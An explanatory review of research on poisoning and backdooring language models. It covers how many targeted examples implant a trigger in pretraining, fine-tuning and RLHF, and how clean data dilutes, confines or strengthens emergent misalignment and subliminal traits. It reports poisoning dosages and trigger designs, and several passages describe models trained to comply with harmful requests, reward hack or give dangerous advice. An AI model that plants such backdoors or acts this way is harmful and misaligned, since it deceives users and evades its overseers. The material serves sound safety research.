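Pretraining 72 models is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests by resuming training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a saved checkpoint. The new targeted behavior was switching from English to German after the trigger. They varied the overall share of targeted examples from 0.1% to 5% by changing how many batches contained targeted examples and how many were in each of those batches. Models trained with very different shares reached similar success rates after the same number of targeted examples.

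Density within a batch was a partial exception. When targeted examples made up a larger part of each affected batch, the model needed more of them in total. The group hypothesizes that learning the behavior takes a certain number of sequential gradient steps (weight updates) on batches that contain targeted examples. Putting more targeted examples in a batch makes that update more precise but doesn't add another step. Batches in these runs held 1,024 examples, so if learning the behavior took five such steps, it would use about 510 targeted examples at a density of 10% and about 2,560 at 50%.

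This would also explain why the number of targeted documents predicts the result so well in pretraining. When those documents are scattered thinly, few batches contain more than one, so the number of documents nearly equals the number of training steps that include one. The hypothesis also fits a test in which the group trained three Pythia checkpoints on batches containing only targeted examples. The checkpoints were taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of ordinary training. With the learning rate held equal, all three had learned the behavior well after four batches, although the last had seen four times as much clean data as the first. But the group did not isolate the effect of the step count, and they say it needs further investigation.

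Later training on clean data weakens a backdoor. The German-switching behavior slowly faded over at least 1,700 further steps on clean text. The rate of fading depended on the density and frequency of the earlier targeted batches, even though the backdoor's success rate had been close to 100% in every case. With only three such runs, the group drew no rule from the differences.

Forgetting suggests when the count should matter and when the share should. Suppose that each targeted example adds one unit to a backdoor's strength, and each clean example erases a small fraction d of the strength built up so far. If k targeted examples are spread evenly through N examples, the final strength is approximately

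k × (1 − e^(−dN)) / (dN)

As long as dN is small, this is close to k, so only the count matters. Once dN is large, it is close to k / (dN), which is proportional to the share k / N. With d at one in a million, 250 targeted examples give a strength of 249 in a training set of 10,000, 238 in 100,000 and 158 in a million, but only 25 in ten million. The model is too simple to predict real runs, partly because the German-switching backdoor faded more slowly over time than a constant d implies. But it shows that a constant count is compatible with gradual forgetting, and that a count that works across one range of dataset sizes might fail at much larger sizes.

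### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found that success in fine-tuning also depended mainly on the number of targeted examples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present, using between 1,000 and 100,000 examples in total. They also repeated the German-switching experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, using training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, success passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 targeted examples, which is 5 to 9% of the smallest set and 0.05 to 0.09% of the largest.

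The word "near-constant" in the paper's title allows for a slight dependence on size. The group used a program that searches for simple formulas to describe the GPT-3.5-turbo results, and it returned

success rate = (2 / n)^(c^k)

where n is the total number of examples, k the number of targeted ones, and c a constant slightly below 1. Solving for the count needed to reach a success rate s gives

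k = ln(ln(n / 2) / ln(1 / s)) / ln(1 / c)

The total appears inside two logarithms, so it has little effect on the number of backdoor examples required. For a success rate of 80%, raising the total from 1,000 to 100,000 examples increases the required number by 17%, whatever the value of c. The group warns that other formulas fit about equally well and that small changes to the data can produce a different one, so the formula describes the range they tested and is a poor basis for extrapolation.

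The number of backdoor examples needed is constant only for a given training recipe. In training sets of 1,000 examples, raising GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate sixteenfold cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20, because each update to the model was larger.

The clean data in the Llama experiment also had two parts, a varying number of ordinary instructions and a set of refusals of harmful requests that lacked the trigger. The number of refusals always equaled the number of targeted examples. The experiment therefore shows that *unrelated* clean data barely dilute a backdoor, but not what happens when the number of closely related clean examples changes. Clarke and colleagues found that adding such examples sometimes made a backdoor stronger.

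Adding a backdoor during pretraining had few side effects. The Pythia model with a backdoor scored within about a point of the original on eight standard tests. Llama changed more after fine-tuning, but most of the change came from the fine-tuning itself rather than the backdoor examples. The original model refused 6% of the harmless XSTest prompts, a version fine-tuned without backdoor examples refused 29%, and a version fine-tuned with 100 backdoor examples among 1,000 refused 39%. With 100 prompts per test, the difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. On ordinary question-answering tests, the fine-tuned version with the backdoor did better than the one without it, possibly because its training data were more varied.

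Later training against the behavior removed much of it. Training GPT-3.5-turbo on 50 to 100 examples of German questions answered in English made its backdoor much weaker, and by 100 examples the backdoor's success rate was below 30%. Similar training almost eliminated the Pythia backdoor. The group did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive a full, realistic post-training process.

### Results that point to the share

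The best-known evidence for a percentage comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. People first compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The chat model then writes its own answers and learns to produce those that the reward model scores highly. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, changed part of a set of about 42,500 comparisons so that the harmful answer was preferred whenever the trigger was present. They then measured how often reward models of two sizes gave the safe answer the higher score on test prompts with the trigger:

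| Share | Count (approximate) | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73% | 76% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 43% | 45% |
| 1% | 425 | 42% | 42% |
| 3% | 1,276 | 38% | 30% |
| 4% | 1,701 | 30% | 31% |
| 5% | 2,127 | 28% | 29% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 27% | 28% |

With the trigger, both reward models' accuracy was already below 50% at the lowest dose, meaning that they scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one more often than not. The effect leveled off at a dose of about 3 to 5%. Accuracy without the trigger did not fall noticeably at any dose.

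The chat model was much harder to change. At doses up to 4%, the trigger did not make its answers reliably harmful. The backdoor appeared at 5% and was stronger at 10%. The threshold was the same at both model sizes.

Rando and Tramèr saw another result as a sign that the share matters more than the count. Two epochs of reinforcement learning at a dose of 3% produced a working backdoor, but a weaker one than a single epoch at 5%. The two-epoch run used targeted prompts about 2,550 times and the one-epoch run about 2,130 times, so the number of exposures alone can't explain the difference. However, the 3% run had fewer distinct targeted prompts and a weaker reward model, which still favored the safe answer in 38% of cases, compared with 28% at 5%. Since every run had the same total number of comparisons, the experiment can't show whether 2,127 targeted comparisons would have been enough in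 a dataset ten times as large.

The same limitation applies to formulas that relate the effect to the share. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, trained models with DPO on preference data in which 0.01 to 5% of examples favored answers that mentioned a particular company or political topic when the trigger was present. They found that the logarithm of the mention rate f rose in a nearly straight line with the share r. For Llama-3-8B and the company Tesla, the fit was

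ln f = 143.37r − 7.41

with an R² of 0.97. Each additional percentage point multiplies the mention rate by about 4.2. The formula gives a rate of 0.06% with no targeted data, 0.25% at a dose of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%.

Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model, but by their own formula, a dose of 0.1% raises the mention rate only from 0.06% to 0.07%. An exponential curve also can't continue for long, because a rate can't exceed 100%. The Tesla fit passes that limit at a dose just above 5%, and the fit for "Trump" in the same model, with an R² of 0.71, passes it before 3%. The exponential is probably the lower part of an S-curve.

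Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, of which 0 to 2% were poisoned. They also report the dose as a share, but it amounts to at most 100 examples. They mainly tested whether model size matters. Larger models learned more from the same dose when the target was compliance with harmful requests (p = 0.001) or political bias (p = 0.02), neither of which needs a trigger. For a backdoor that made models write insecure code, the trend had the same direction but could be chance (p = 0.13). One model family, Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend for the first two behaviors. The effect of size did not seem to depend on the dose, although the lowest dose tested above zero was 0.5%.

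If larger models also learn backdoors from fewer examples, that effect could offset some dilution by clean data and keep the number of examples needed in pretraining constant. Souly's group tested only a fourfold range of clean data at one model size, so dilution could still occur beyond that range.

### Training stage, breadth and design

These results differ less as counts than as percentages. In the RLHF experiment, 212 comparisons were enough to reverse the reward model's preferences, which is close to the 250 documents that worked in pretraining. Both are cases of supervised learning, where the training data contain the desired output. The chat model, however, needed about ten times as many targeted examples. The most likely reason is that it was trained with reinforcement learning, where those examples supply only the prompts. The model has to produce a harmful answer on its own before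 the reward model can reinforce it, and it may rarely do so.

The breadth of the behavior probably contributes. When Rando and Tramèr limited the targeted comparisons to one harmful topic, a dose of 3% was enough for the chat model, but the backdoor worked poorly on other topics. Concentrating the examples also raises their share among prompts on that topic, so this result does not separate the effect of breadth from the effect of that higher share.

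Breadth can't be the whole explanation, because supervised fine-tuning taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct an equally broad backdoor with far fewer examples. In one run with 100 targeted examples, the model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, and the test questions were not in the training data. In the RLHF experiment, however, supervised training alone did not produce a backdoor that carried over to new prompts, even at doses of 5% and 10%. The two experiments used different models and data. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already had safety training, and its fine-tuning data paired the targeted examples with an equal number of refusals, which may have made the trigger's role clearer.

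The design of a backdoor can matter more than the number or share of poisoned examples. When Fu and colleagues changed only the trigger, at a fixed dose of 3%, the rise in Llama-3-8B's mention rate ranged from 5 to 97 percentage points. With the trigger and dose both fixed, the average rise across four topics ranged from less than 1 point to 82 points among 22 models. In *PoisonForge*, the success rate at a dose of 1% exceeded 70% in 11 of 12 models under the conditions where each was most susceptible, and the design of the targeted data affected success more than model size did. A threshold of 250 documents, or of 5%, therefore applies only to the behavior and design tested.

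The share has a clearer role when there is no trigger and the bad data damage the model in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, replaced part of the pretraining data with corrupted tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity approximately followed a power law,

increase ≈ C × share^a

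A standard argument predicts a = 2. A small share of bad data moves the weights by an amount proportional to the share, and near the best weights the loss rises with the square of the distance, so doubling the share should quadruple the damage. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues show mathematically that rare but very influential examples in the clean data could cause this. Their result is consistent with backdoors depending on a constant number of examples. Corrupted text without a trigger and clean text push the same predictions in different directions, so it makes sense for their proportions to matter. Clean text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so training on it does little to make the model unlearn what follows the trigger.

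### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

A theoretical proposal seems at first to suggest that the share matters. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjectured that if even the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples to classify a given input correctly, no defense can tolerate more than on the order of N / n bad examples in a training set of N. For a task that needs 1,000 clean examples, the limit is on the order of 1,000 bad examples in a training set of one million and 10,000 in a training set of ten million, which is 0.1% in both cases.

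Intuitively, suppose a learner needs at least n examples to learn the task, and one example in n is bad. A random sample of n then contains one bad example on average, so the learner can't count on getting n clean examples.

Wang and colleagues proved the relation for several simple tasks. In one of them, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to learn which of k labels goes with each group. It needs on the order of k examples, because with far fewer it would probably never see a given group. Each group makes up about 1/k of the N training examples, so an adversary who swaps the labels of two groups changes about 2N / k examples. The result looks exactly like clean data from a task in which those two labels are reversed, so no method can detect the swap. The share of changed examples that a learner can tolerate is therefore on the order of 1/k.

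A known defense comes within a constant factor of the limit. It splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote. With a million examples and 1,000 parts, each model gets the 1,000 examples it needs. Each bad example can affect only one model, so if the models would otherwise all agree, it takes at least 500 bad examples to change the outcome.

The conjecture is about the limits of the best possible defense, whereas Souly and colleagues measured ordinary training, which has no defense. A single model learns from every document, and no voting step cancels the effect of the 250 targeted ones. Ordinary training can therefore fail at a constant number of bad documents even if a better method could tolerate a number that grows with the dataset. Together, the conjecture and the measurements imply that the gap between ordinary training and the best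 defense widens as datasets grow. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier theoretical work by Gao and colleagues, which suggests that defense is possible when the number of bad examples grows more slowly than the training set, including when it stays constant.

That defense would be hard to use in language model pretraining. A developer would need at least 501 parts to guarantee that 250 documents reach fewer than half of the models. Splitting 260 billion tokens that way would leave each model about 520 million, less than a tenth of the smallest training set in the pretraining experiment. The conjecture also concerns classification, and it assumes an adversary who knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove examples as well as add them. It therefore doesn't give a threshold for a language model that learns to write gibberish after a trigger.

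## What the clean data does to the effect of the targeted data

In the pretraining experiments, unrelated clean data hardly weakened the backdoors, and about 250 targeted documents were enough to create one at every dataset size. Other behaviors depend heavily on the clean data. Adding more can weaken a behavior until it disappears, confine it to prompts that contain a particular cue, or bring out a behavior that the targeted examples don't produce alone. The outcome depends mostly on how closely the clean examples resemble the targeted ones, and on whether the targeted ones contain a cue that the clean ones lack.

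### Dilution

Some of the clearest dilution occurs in subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's data even though the data seem unrelated to that trait. For example, a teacher with a preference for owls generates lists of numbers, and a student that started from the same weights can acquire the preference by training on them.

Clarke and colleagues cite a dilution result from *Towards understanding subliminal learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025). Transfer nearly disappeared when 75% of the data came from the teacher with the trait and 25% from a teacher without it. Both teachers' lists answer the same kind of prompt, so every clean list directly counteracts the trait, unlike clean text without the trigger in a backdoor experiment.

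*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports a full sweep of the share of biased data. Its training sets held 10,000 number lists from a teacher that preferred one of four animals, with a varying share replaced by random numbers or by lists from an unbiased teacher. The student's preference for the animal rose with the share of biased lists. The paper introduces SALVE, a method that searches for a prompt that could account for a dataset. SALVE began to identify the animal at the same doses at which the student's preference began to rise, so in these datasets there was no range of doses where the student changed but SALVE could not detect the bias.

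Such sweeps need several datasets per dose as well as several training runs. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the random seed used to generate the teacher's lists affected transfer much more than the training seed did. Three students trained on one set of lists may therefore show similar transfer and still give a misleading point on the curve.

Clean data on the wrong subject may not dilute a behavior at all. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on about 1,000 examples of sensible advice, such as keeping and sharing research data so others can reproduce the results. The models then gave similar advice where it was harmful, for instance about the personal data of an app's users. The rate of misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% to 12–31%, depending on the model.

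Adding general safety examples did not reliably lower that rate. The rate stayed high even with 4,000 examples, when the research advice made up only about 20% of the training set. Adding good answers to privacy questions removed most or all of the problem. Similarly, in the refusal experiments, a few hundred closely matched harmless prompts had more effect than thousands of general instructions.

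### Confinement to a cue

A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example can misbehave much more broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, models trained to write insecure code without telling the user have also praised Nazis and given dangerous medical advice. A common remedy is to mix in clean data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that the misbehavior often remains after this, but only on prompts that resemble the bad training examples.

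They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat, at doses from 0 to 100%, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on each mixture with at least three seeds. The test consisted of eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", with 100 sampled answers each. They asked the questions once with no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and once with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The rates of misaligned answers were as follows:

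| Insecure code | GPT-4o, no system prompt | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, no system prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Without the coding prompt, both models looked nearly harmless at every dose up to 90%. In earlier work that Dubiński's group cites, GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts evoked coding. A 10% share of ordinary chat therefore seems to remove almost all misbehavior on ordinary prompts, although the figures come from separate experiments.

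With the coding prompt, most of the effect was present at a dose of 20%. Raising the dose from 20 to 90% increased the rate of misaligned answers by less than 3 percentage points in GPT-4o and 12 in GPT-4.1. Models trained on only 5% insecure code still showed some misalignment. The coding prompt alone did not cause the misalignment, because GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers to it. Other coding cues also raised the rate, including a web application template and, to a lesser extent, a note that the user was a Python programmer. The group repeated the experiment with the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same pattern for insecure code and bad security advice.

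Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit the bad examples by changing its behavior either everywhere or only in contexts like those of the examples. Either change fits a training set that contains only insecure code. Once the set includes ordinary chat, a change everywhere makes the model worse at predicting the chat, so training favors the narrower change. The model's bad behavior in that context is still broad, since the coding prompt leads it to give bad answers on subjects unrelated to code.

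The chat in this experiment differs from the code in subject and format, which gives the model many ways to tell them apart. The group therefore also ran an experiment using only recipes. Recipes for fish and seafood contained a poisonous ingredient, such as oleander leaves, while the others were safe. The poisonous recipes made up 10, 20 or 30% of the mixture. Each test question had an ordinary version and one about fish or the sea.

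At a dose of 20%, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip. It gave none on the ordinary versions of these questions. These two results are among the more striking of the eight questions, and the rates are much lower than with insecure code.

The confinement was also less complete than the paper's main text suggests. The main text reports no misaligned answers to ordinary questions at any dose, but the appendix describes some in GPT-4.1 even at a dose of 10%, and more at higher doses. So whether clean data fully confine a behavior can depend on the model as well as the mixture.

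Fine-tuning on clean data after the targeted data left much less of the conditional misbehavior than mixing the same kinds of data together, but didn't remove it entirely. Dubiński's group fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of helpful chat. With the coding prompt, the final model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without the prompt but far below the 22 to 25% that mixtures produced.

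### Questions whose curves rise and fall

In the insecure-code sweep, the average rate of misaligned answers with the coding prompt rose steadily with the dose, but some individual questions did not follow this pattern. When offered a single wish, to be fulfilled no matter what it took, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers more often at an intermediate dose than at a higher one. On other questions, misalignment was absent at low doses and then appeared abruptly.

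The decline is probably not due to chance. The group trained models with six random seeds instead of three at doses of 20, 50 and 90%, and the 95% confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. Choosing the highest and lowest points after seeing the curve makes this comparison look somewhat stronger than it is, but the extra seeds make up for much of that.

Nobody has explained these curves. Dubiński and colleagues conclude only that the clean and bad examples interact in a more complicated way than simple dilution. An average over eight questions can rise smoothly while the answer to one of them becomes safer with more bad data. An experimenter who tests only two or three doses, or reports only the average, would miss this.

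### Is clean data needed for confinement?

Confinement can also occur with no clean data. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) follows up on an experiment by Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), who used 90 examples to give a model Hitler's persona. Those examples all used an unusual answer format and were mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples, so the dose was 2.9%. The persona appeared only when a prompt asked for that format. Saxena asked whether the ordinary examples had taught the model this restriction.

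Saxena fine-tuned three open models on harmful medical advice alone. Every training prompt asked the model to put its answer between start and end tags, and every answer did so. The rates of misaligned answers to unrelated questions, with and without that request, were as follows:

| Model | Tags requested | No tags requested |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 0.2% |
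| Gemma 3 12B | 12.2% | 1.0% |

Adding harmless medical answers without tags hardly changed the result. The three models then gave misaligned answers 11.8 to 21.8% of the time with the tags and 0.2 to 0.5% without them. The cue still worked when Saxena reworded the request for tags. Qwen's rate fell by about half, to 10 or 11%, but remained far above its rate without the request.

Saxena's results for other subjects don't fully support his conclusion that mixing plays no role in confining the misbehavior. After training on risky financial advice with tags and no clean data, the models still gave misaligned answers 6 to 16% of the time when they weren't asked for tags. In Llama the rate was 13.8% without the request and 21.3% with it. The reported rates for finance and sports are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests about 80 answers per rate, compared with 400 in the medical experiment.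 With so few answers, the difference in Llama could be due to chance. Saxena attributes the leakage to the overlap between financial ideas and general knowledge but doesn't test that explanation.

Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on risky financial advice, and their results help reconcile the two findings. Their first comparison used 6,000 risky examples and no clean data. Students trained without a special system prompt gave misaligned answers 54.0% of the time. When every training example had the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the rate was 53.4% with that prompt and 11.3% without it. At a low learning rate, the prompt alone was enough to confine most of the misbehavior to answers given with it, as in Saxena's experiments. At a higher learning rate, students trained with the prompt misbehaved about as much without it as students that had never seen it.

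At the higher learning rate, the group added 30,000 general instructions. The table gives the range of misaligned answers over the runs:

| Risky examples | Cue in the risky examples | Clean examples | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | None | 0 | – | 19.0 to 25.0% |
| 1,500 | None | 30,000 | – | 3.4 to 6.4% |
| 1,500 | "Evil assistant" prompt | 30,000 | 49.4 to 54.2% | 3.3 to 5.4% |
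| 6,000 | Meaningless tag | 30,000 | 38.7 to 43.5% | at most 3.6% |

The model's rate before fine-tuning was 4.8%. When training included no cue, the clean data diluted the misbehavior to that starting level. When training included a cue, the clean data removed the misbehavior on ordinary prompts but left it intact on prompts with the cue. Some of the effect of the "evil assistant" prompt may come from its wording, which is an instruction to behave badly, but the tag has no such meaning and gave a similar result.

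A distinctive cue in every bad example can therefore be enough to confine a behavior to prompts with that cue, but only with some models, subjects and learning rates. Clean data without the cue confine the behavior more reliably, and seem to matter more when the cue is less distinctive. For example, insecure code always appears in a coding context, but models trained only on insecure code also misbehave on ordinary questions.

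### Clean data that strengthens a behavior

In all of these experiments, the targeted data had an effect before anyone added clean data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, however, Clarke and colleagues describe targeted data that has little or no effect until clean data is added. Their main experiment used subliminal learning with a trigger. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The same model, without the German instruction, continued lists for users with other names or no name. A filter kept only lists of integers, so the training data contained no German words.

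A student trained on 5,000 of Michael's lists never answered conversational questions in German. When the group added clean lists to those 5,000, German replies to prompts with the name Michael became more common as the dose fell, reaching 72.0% with 100,000 clean lists, a dose of 4.8%. Prompts with other names, or with none, still received no German replies. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller open model, went from 0 to 98.7% in a similar sweep with 15,000 targeted lists.

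In the replacement design, with 30,000 lists in total, the rate was 0% when all the lists were clean, peaked at 58.7% when 30% were targeted, and returned to 0% when all were targeted. The exact peak is uncertain, because in a second set of runs with newly generated lists, the average was 36.7% with 30% targeted, and the maximum was 46.0% with 35% targeted.

The extra training steps in larger mixtures did not cause the increase, since students trained equally long on the 5,000 targeted lists alone produced no German. Training on 100,000 targeted lists for 7,820 steps produced at most 4.0% German replies, and these were about as common with names that never appeared in training as with Michael. Repetition was not necessary either, since students that saw each of 50,000 targeted and a million clean lists only once reached 84.0%.

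When the group removed the trigger names from every list, the rate fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had exceeded 90%. The clean data also had to resemble the targeted data. Training on 10,000 targeted and 20,000 clean lists gave a rate of 33.6%. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions reduced it to 0%, and replacing half of them reduced it to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers to the instructions.

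### The same effect without hidden traits

The effect seen with number lists from a German-speaking teacher might have been peculiar to subliminal learning, so Clarke and colleagues also tested data that involve no teacher. One set consisted of bird names from an 1838 book by the naturalist John James Audubon. Models fine-tuned on names no longer in use can adopt a 19th-century persona and give old-fashioned answers to questions about other subjects.

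After training on 600 archaic names, all requested by "Michael", Qwen3-8B showed the persona in 8.1% of its answers to him. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with names from the same book that are still in use, raised this to 71.9%. The model rarely showed the persona to the other users. In a control for the extra training, Gemma trained for the same number of steps on the same number of examples, but with only 100 archaic names. It showed the persona at a rate of 7.7%, compared with 77.3% for 600 archaic names.

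These rates are overestimates because the model that judged the answers was too lenient. When a person checked 220 of Gemma's flagged answers, only 55.5% showed a coherent 19th-century persona, and many of the others contained only archaic fragments. The comparison between mixtures is more reliable, since these fragments also appeared only for Michael.

The clean data that produced the highest persona rate were the modern names of the same birds that appeared in the targeted examples. In training sets of 5,000 with 4% archaic names, they gave a persona rate of 60.1% in Qwen, compared with about 40% for other bird names. General instructions produced almost no persona. With the total fixed at 5,000, Qwen's persona rate was highest at doses of 2% to 15% and at most 4.9% at doses of 60% or more.

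A third experiment used reward hacking, in which a model games the stated scoring rule instead of doing the task well. In each targeted example, the system prompt made passing the grading script the only goal. This is inoculation prompting, which requests unwanted behavior during training so that the model links the behavior to the request and avoids it elsewhere. The clean examples were the original model's own answers to similar tasks, with an ordinary system prompt. All training sets had 970 examples, so every run took the same number of steps.

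After training only on reward hacking, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions when the inoculation prompt was present, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When reward hacking made up 20% or 27% of the training data, the rate was 15.7%. Under the ordinary system prompt, the rate stayed near its starting level. Reporting each run at its worst point in training explains only a small part of the increase, since students trained only on clean examples reached 5.4% by the same measure. The effect is smaller than with German or birds, but the behavior is more serious. For example, one student advised waiting when a child might have swallowed a button battery.

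Less closely matched clean data had a smaller effect here too. At a 20% dose, the rate was 9.7% with one set of general instructions as the clean data and 6.0% with grade-school math problems, the latter no higher than with reward hacking alone.

The effect even appeared in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all as 7. The training set also contained correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The trained network classified 9.8% of test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 when they had the patch. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training set raised this rate to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 extra images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the larger training set alone does not explain the increase.

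The digit experiment also shows that the same clean data can both confine a behavior and strengthen it. Without the clean images of 0 to 4, the network classified 83.5% of *unpatched* test images of those digits as 7, because it had learned that these digits were 7s with or without a patch. The clean images corrected that error. The network then relied on the patch, so it also mislabeled patched images of digits that had never been mislabeled in training.

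### The minimum count

However many clean examples there were, the targeted ones had to reach a minimum count. With 100,000 clean number lists, the German replies to Michael at the end of training were as follows:

| Targeted lists | German replies |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 18.0% |
| 650 | 32.7% |
| 1,500 | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 72.0% |

The threshold lies between 400 and 500 lists, and the curve is close to saturation by 1,500. That threshold holds only for batches of 128 examples. With 500 targeted lists, no run produced any German with batches of 16, 32 or 64, one of three runs did with batches of 128, and all three did with batches of 256.

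This is surprising, because smaller batches spread the targeted examples over more training steps. If success depended on the number of steps that include a targeted example, as Souly and colleagues suggested for backdoors, smaller batches should have helped. The effect seemed to need an average of about one targeted example per batch. This is only a rough guide, since 1,500 targeted lists still gave peak rates of 42 to 62% when there were so many clean lists that batches averaged only half a targeted list each.

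Clean data are also unnecessary when there are enough targeted examples. Gemma began to answer Michael in German after training on about 50,000 targeted lists alone, and did so every time after 200,000. It still never answered other names in German, so the behavior was again confined to its target without clean data. Qwen showed almost no effect even after 100,000 lists.

The training method also matters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to the use of LoRA, but Gemma also learned the German behavior when Clarke's group trained all its weights. The behavior later vanished in six of the nine full fine-tuning runs, so it seems to last less reliably than with LoRA. The student never learned the behavior with a simpler optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight adjustments). Clarke and colleagues have not tested the effect in pretraining or in large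 language models.

### A regression model

Every targeted example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), so a student trained only on these examples could associate the trait with either one. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which rules out the task as the explanation and leaves the trigger.

Clarke and colleagues express this as a ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large coefficients. Let θ be the amount of the trait in each targeted example. The fit attributes a part t to the task and a part g to the trigger. The other symbols are

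- n_p, the number of targeted examples
- n_c, the number of clean examples
- q, the similarity of the clean task to the targeted one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical apart from the trigger)
- a, the strength of the penalty on attributing the trait to the task
- c, the strength of the penalty on attributing it to the trigger

The fit chooses t and g to minimize

n_p (θ − t − g)² + (a + q n_c) t² + c g²

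The first term is the error on the targeted examples. In the second term, q n_c t² is the error on the clean examples, where the fit predicts some of the trait because of the task but the examples show none. The remaining terms are the penalty, which acts like *a* extra examples of the task without the trait and *c* extra examples of the trigger without the trait.

At the minimum, both derivatives are zero, which gives

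(a + q n_c) t = c g = n_p (θ − t − g)

The part attributed to the task is therefore t = c g / (a + q n_c), and the part that the fit leaves unexplained is θ − t − g = c g / n_p. Together with g, these parts add up to θ:

θ = g (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

The fraction of the trait attributed to the trigger is L = g/θ, so

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

The model assumes that chat prompts can contain the name Michael but never the number task, so only the part attributed to the name can affect a conversation, and a higher L means more German replies. It also assumes that a is much smaller than c. The task fills the whole prompt and sets the format of the answer, while the name is one word, so tying the trait to the task takes a smaller change in the weights than tying it to the name.

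With a = 50 and c = 1,500, which Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, and with n_p = 5,000 and q = 1, the trait divides as follows:

| Clean examples | Attributed to the name (L) | Attributed to the task | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 5,000 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

Without clean data, the fit ties almost all of the trait to the number task, where it can't show in a conversation. A thousand clean examples move more than a third of it to the name. Unrelated clean data have q = 0 and leave L at 0.03, which matches the failure of general instructions in the German and bird experiments. The formula also implies a minimum number of targeted examples, because even with unlimited clean data, L approaches 1 / (1 + c/n_p), which is 0.77 for 5,000 targeted examples and 0.25 for 500.

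Measurements of the students' internal activity support the idea. Clarke and colleagues found the direction in which the original model's activity moves when it is told to answer in German, then measured how far fine-tuning had moved each student along it. A student trained on 100,000 targeted lists alone had moved 100 units for prompts with Michael and 51 for other names, though it still answered in English. A student trained on 5,000 of those lists and 100,000 clean ones had moved 600 units for Michael, and its shift for other names was almost at right angles to the German direction. The targeted lists alone had pushed the model slightly toward German whichever name the prompt contained, and the clean lists made the shift large and specific to Michael. This comparison covers only one student of each kind.

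### Where the formula fails

The formula puts the peak of the fixed-size curve in the wrong place. With a fixed total and a targeted share x, and with a small enough to ignore, L is largest when 1/x + 1/(q(1 − x)) is smallest. That happens at

x = √q / (1 + √q)

With q = 1, the peak is at a dose of 50%, but the German experiment peaked at 30 to 35%. The scale of the measurements can't explain the difference, because if German replies always become more common as L rises, their rate and L must peak at the same dose. A peak at 30% requires a q of about 0.18, which seems too low for clean lists that differed from the targeted ones mainly in the user's name. In the bird experiment, a peak at 10% would require a q of about 0.01. The clean data would then be almost unrelated to the targeted data, and under the formula, unrelated data have no effect.

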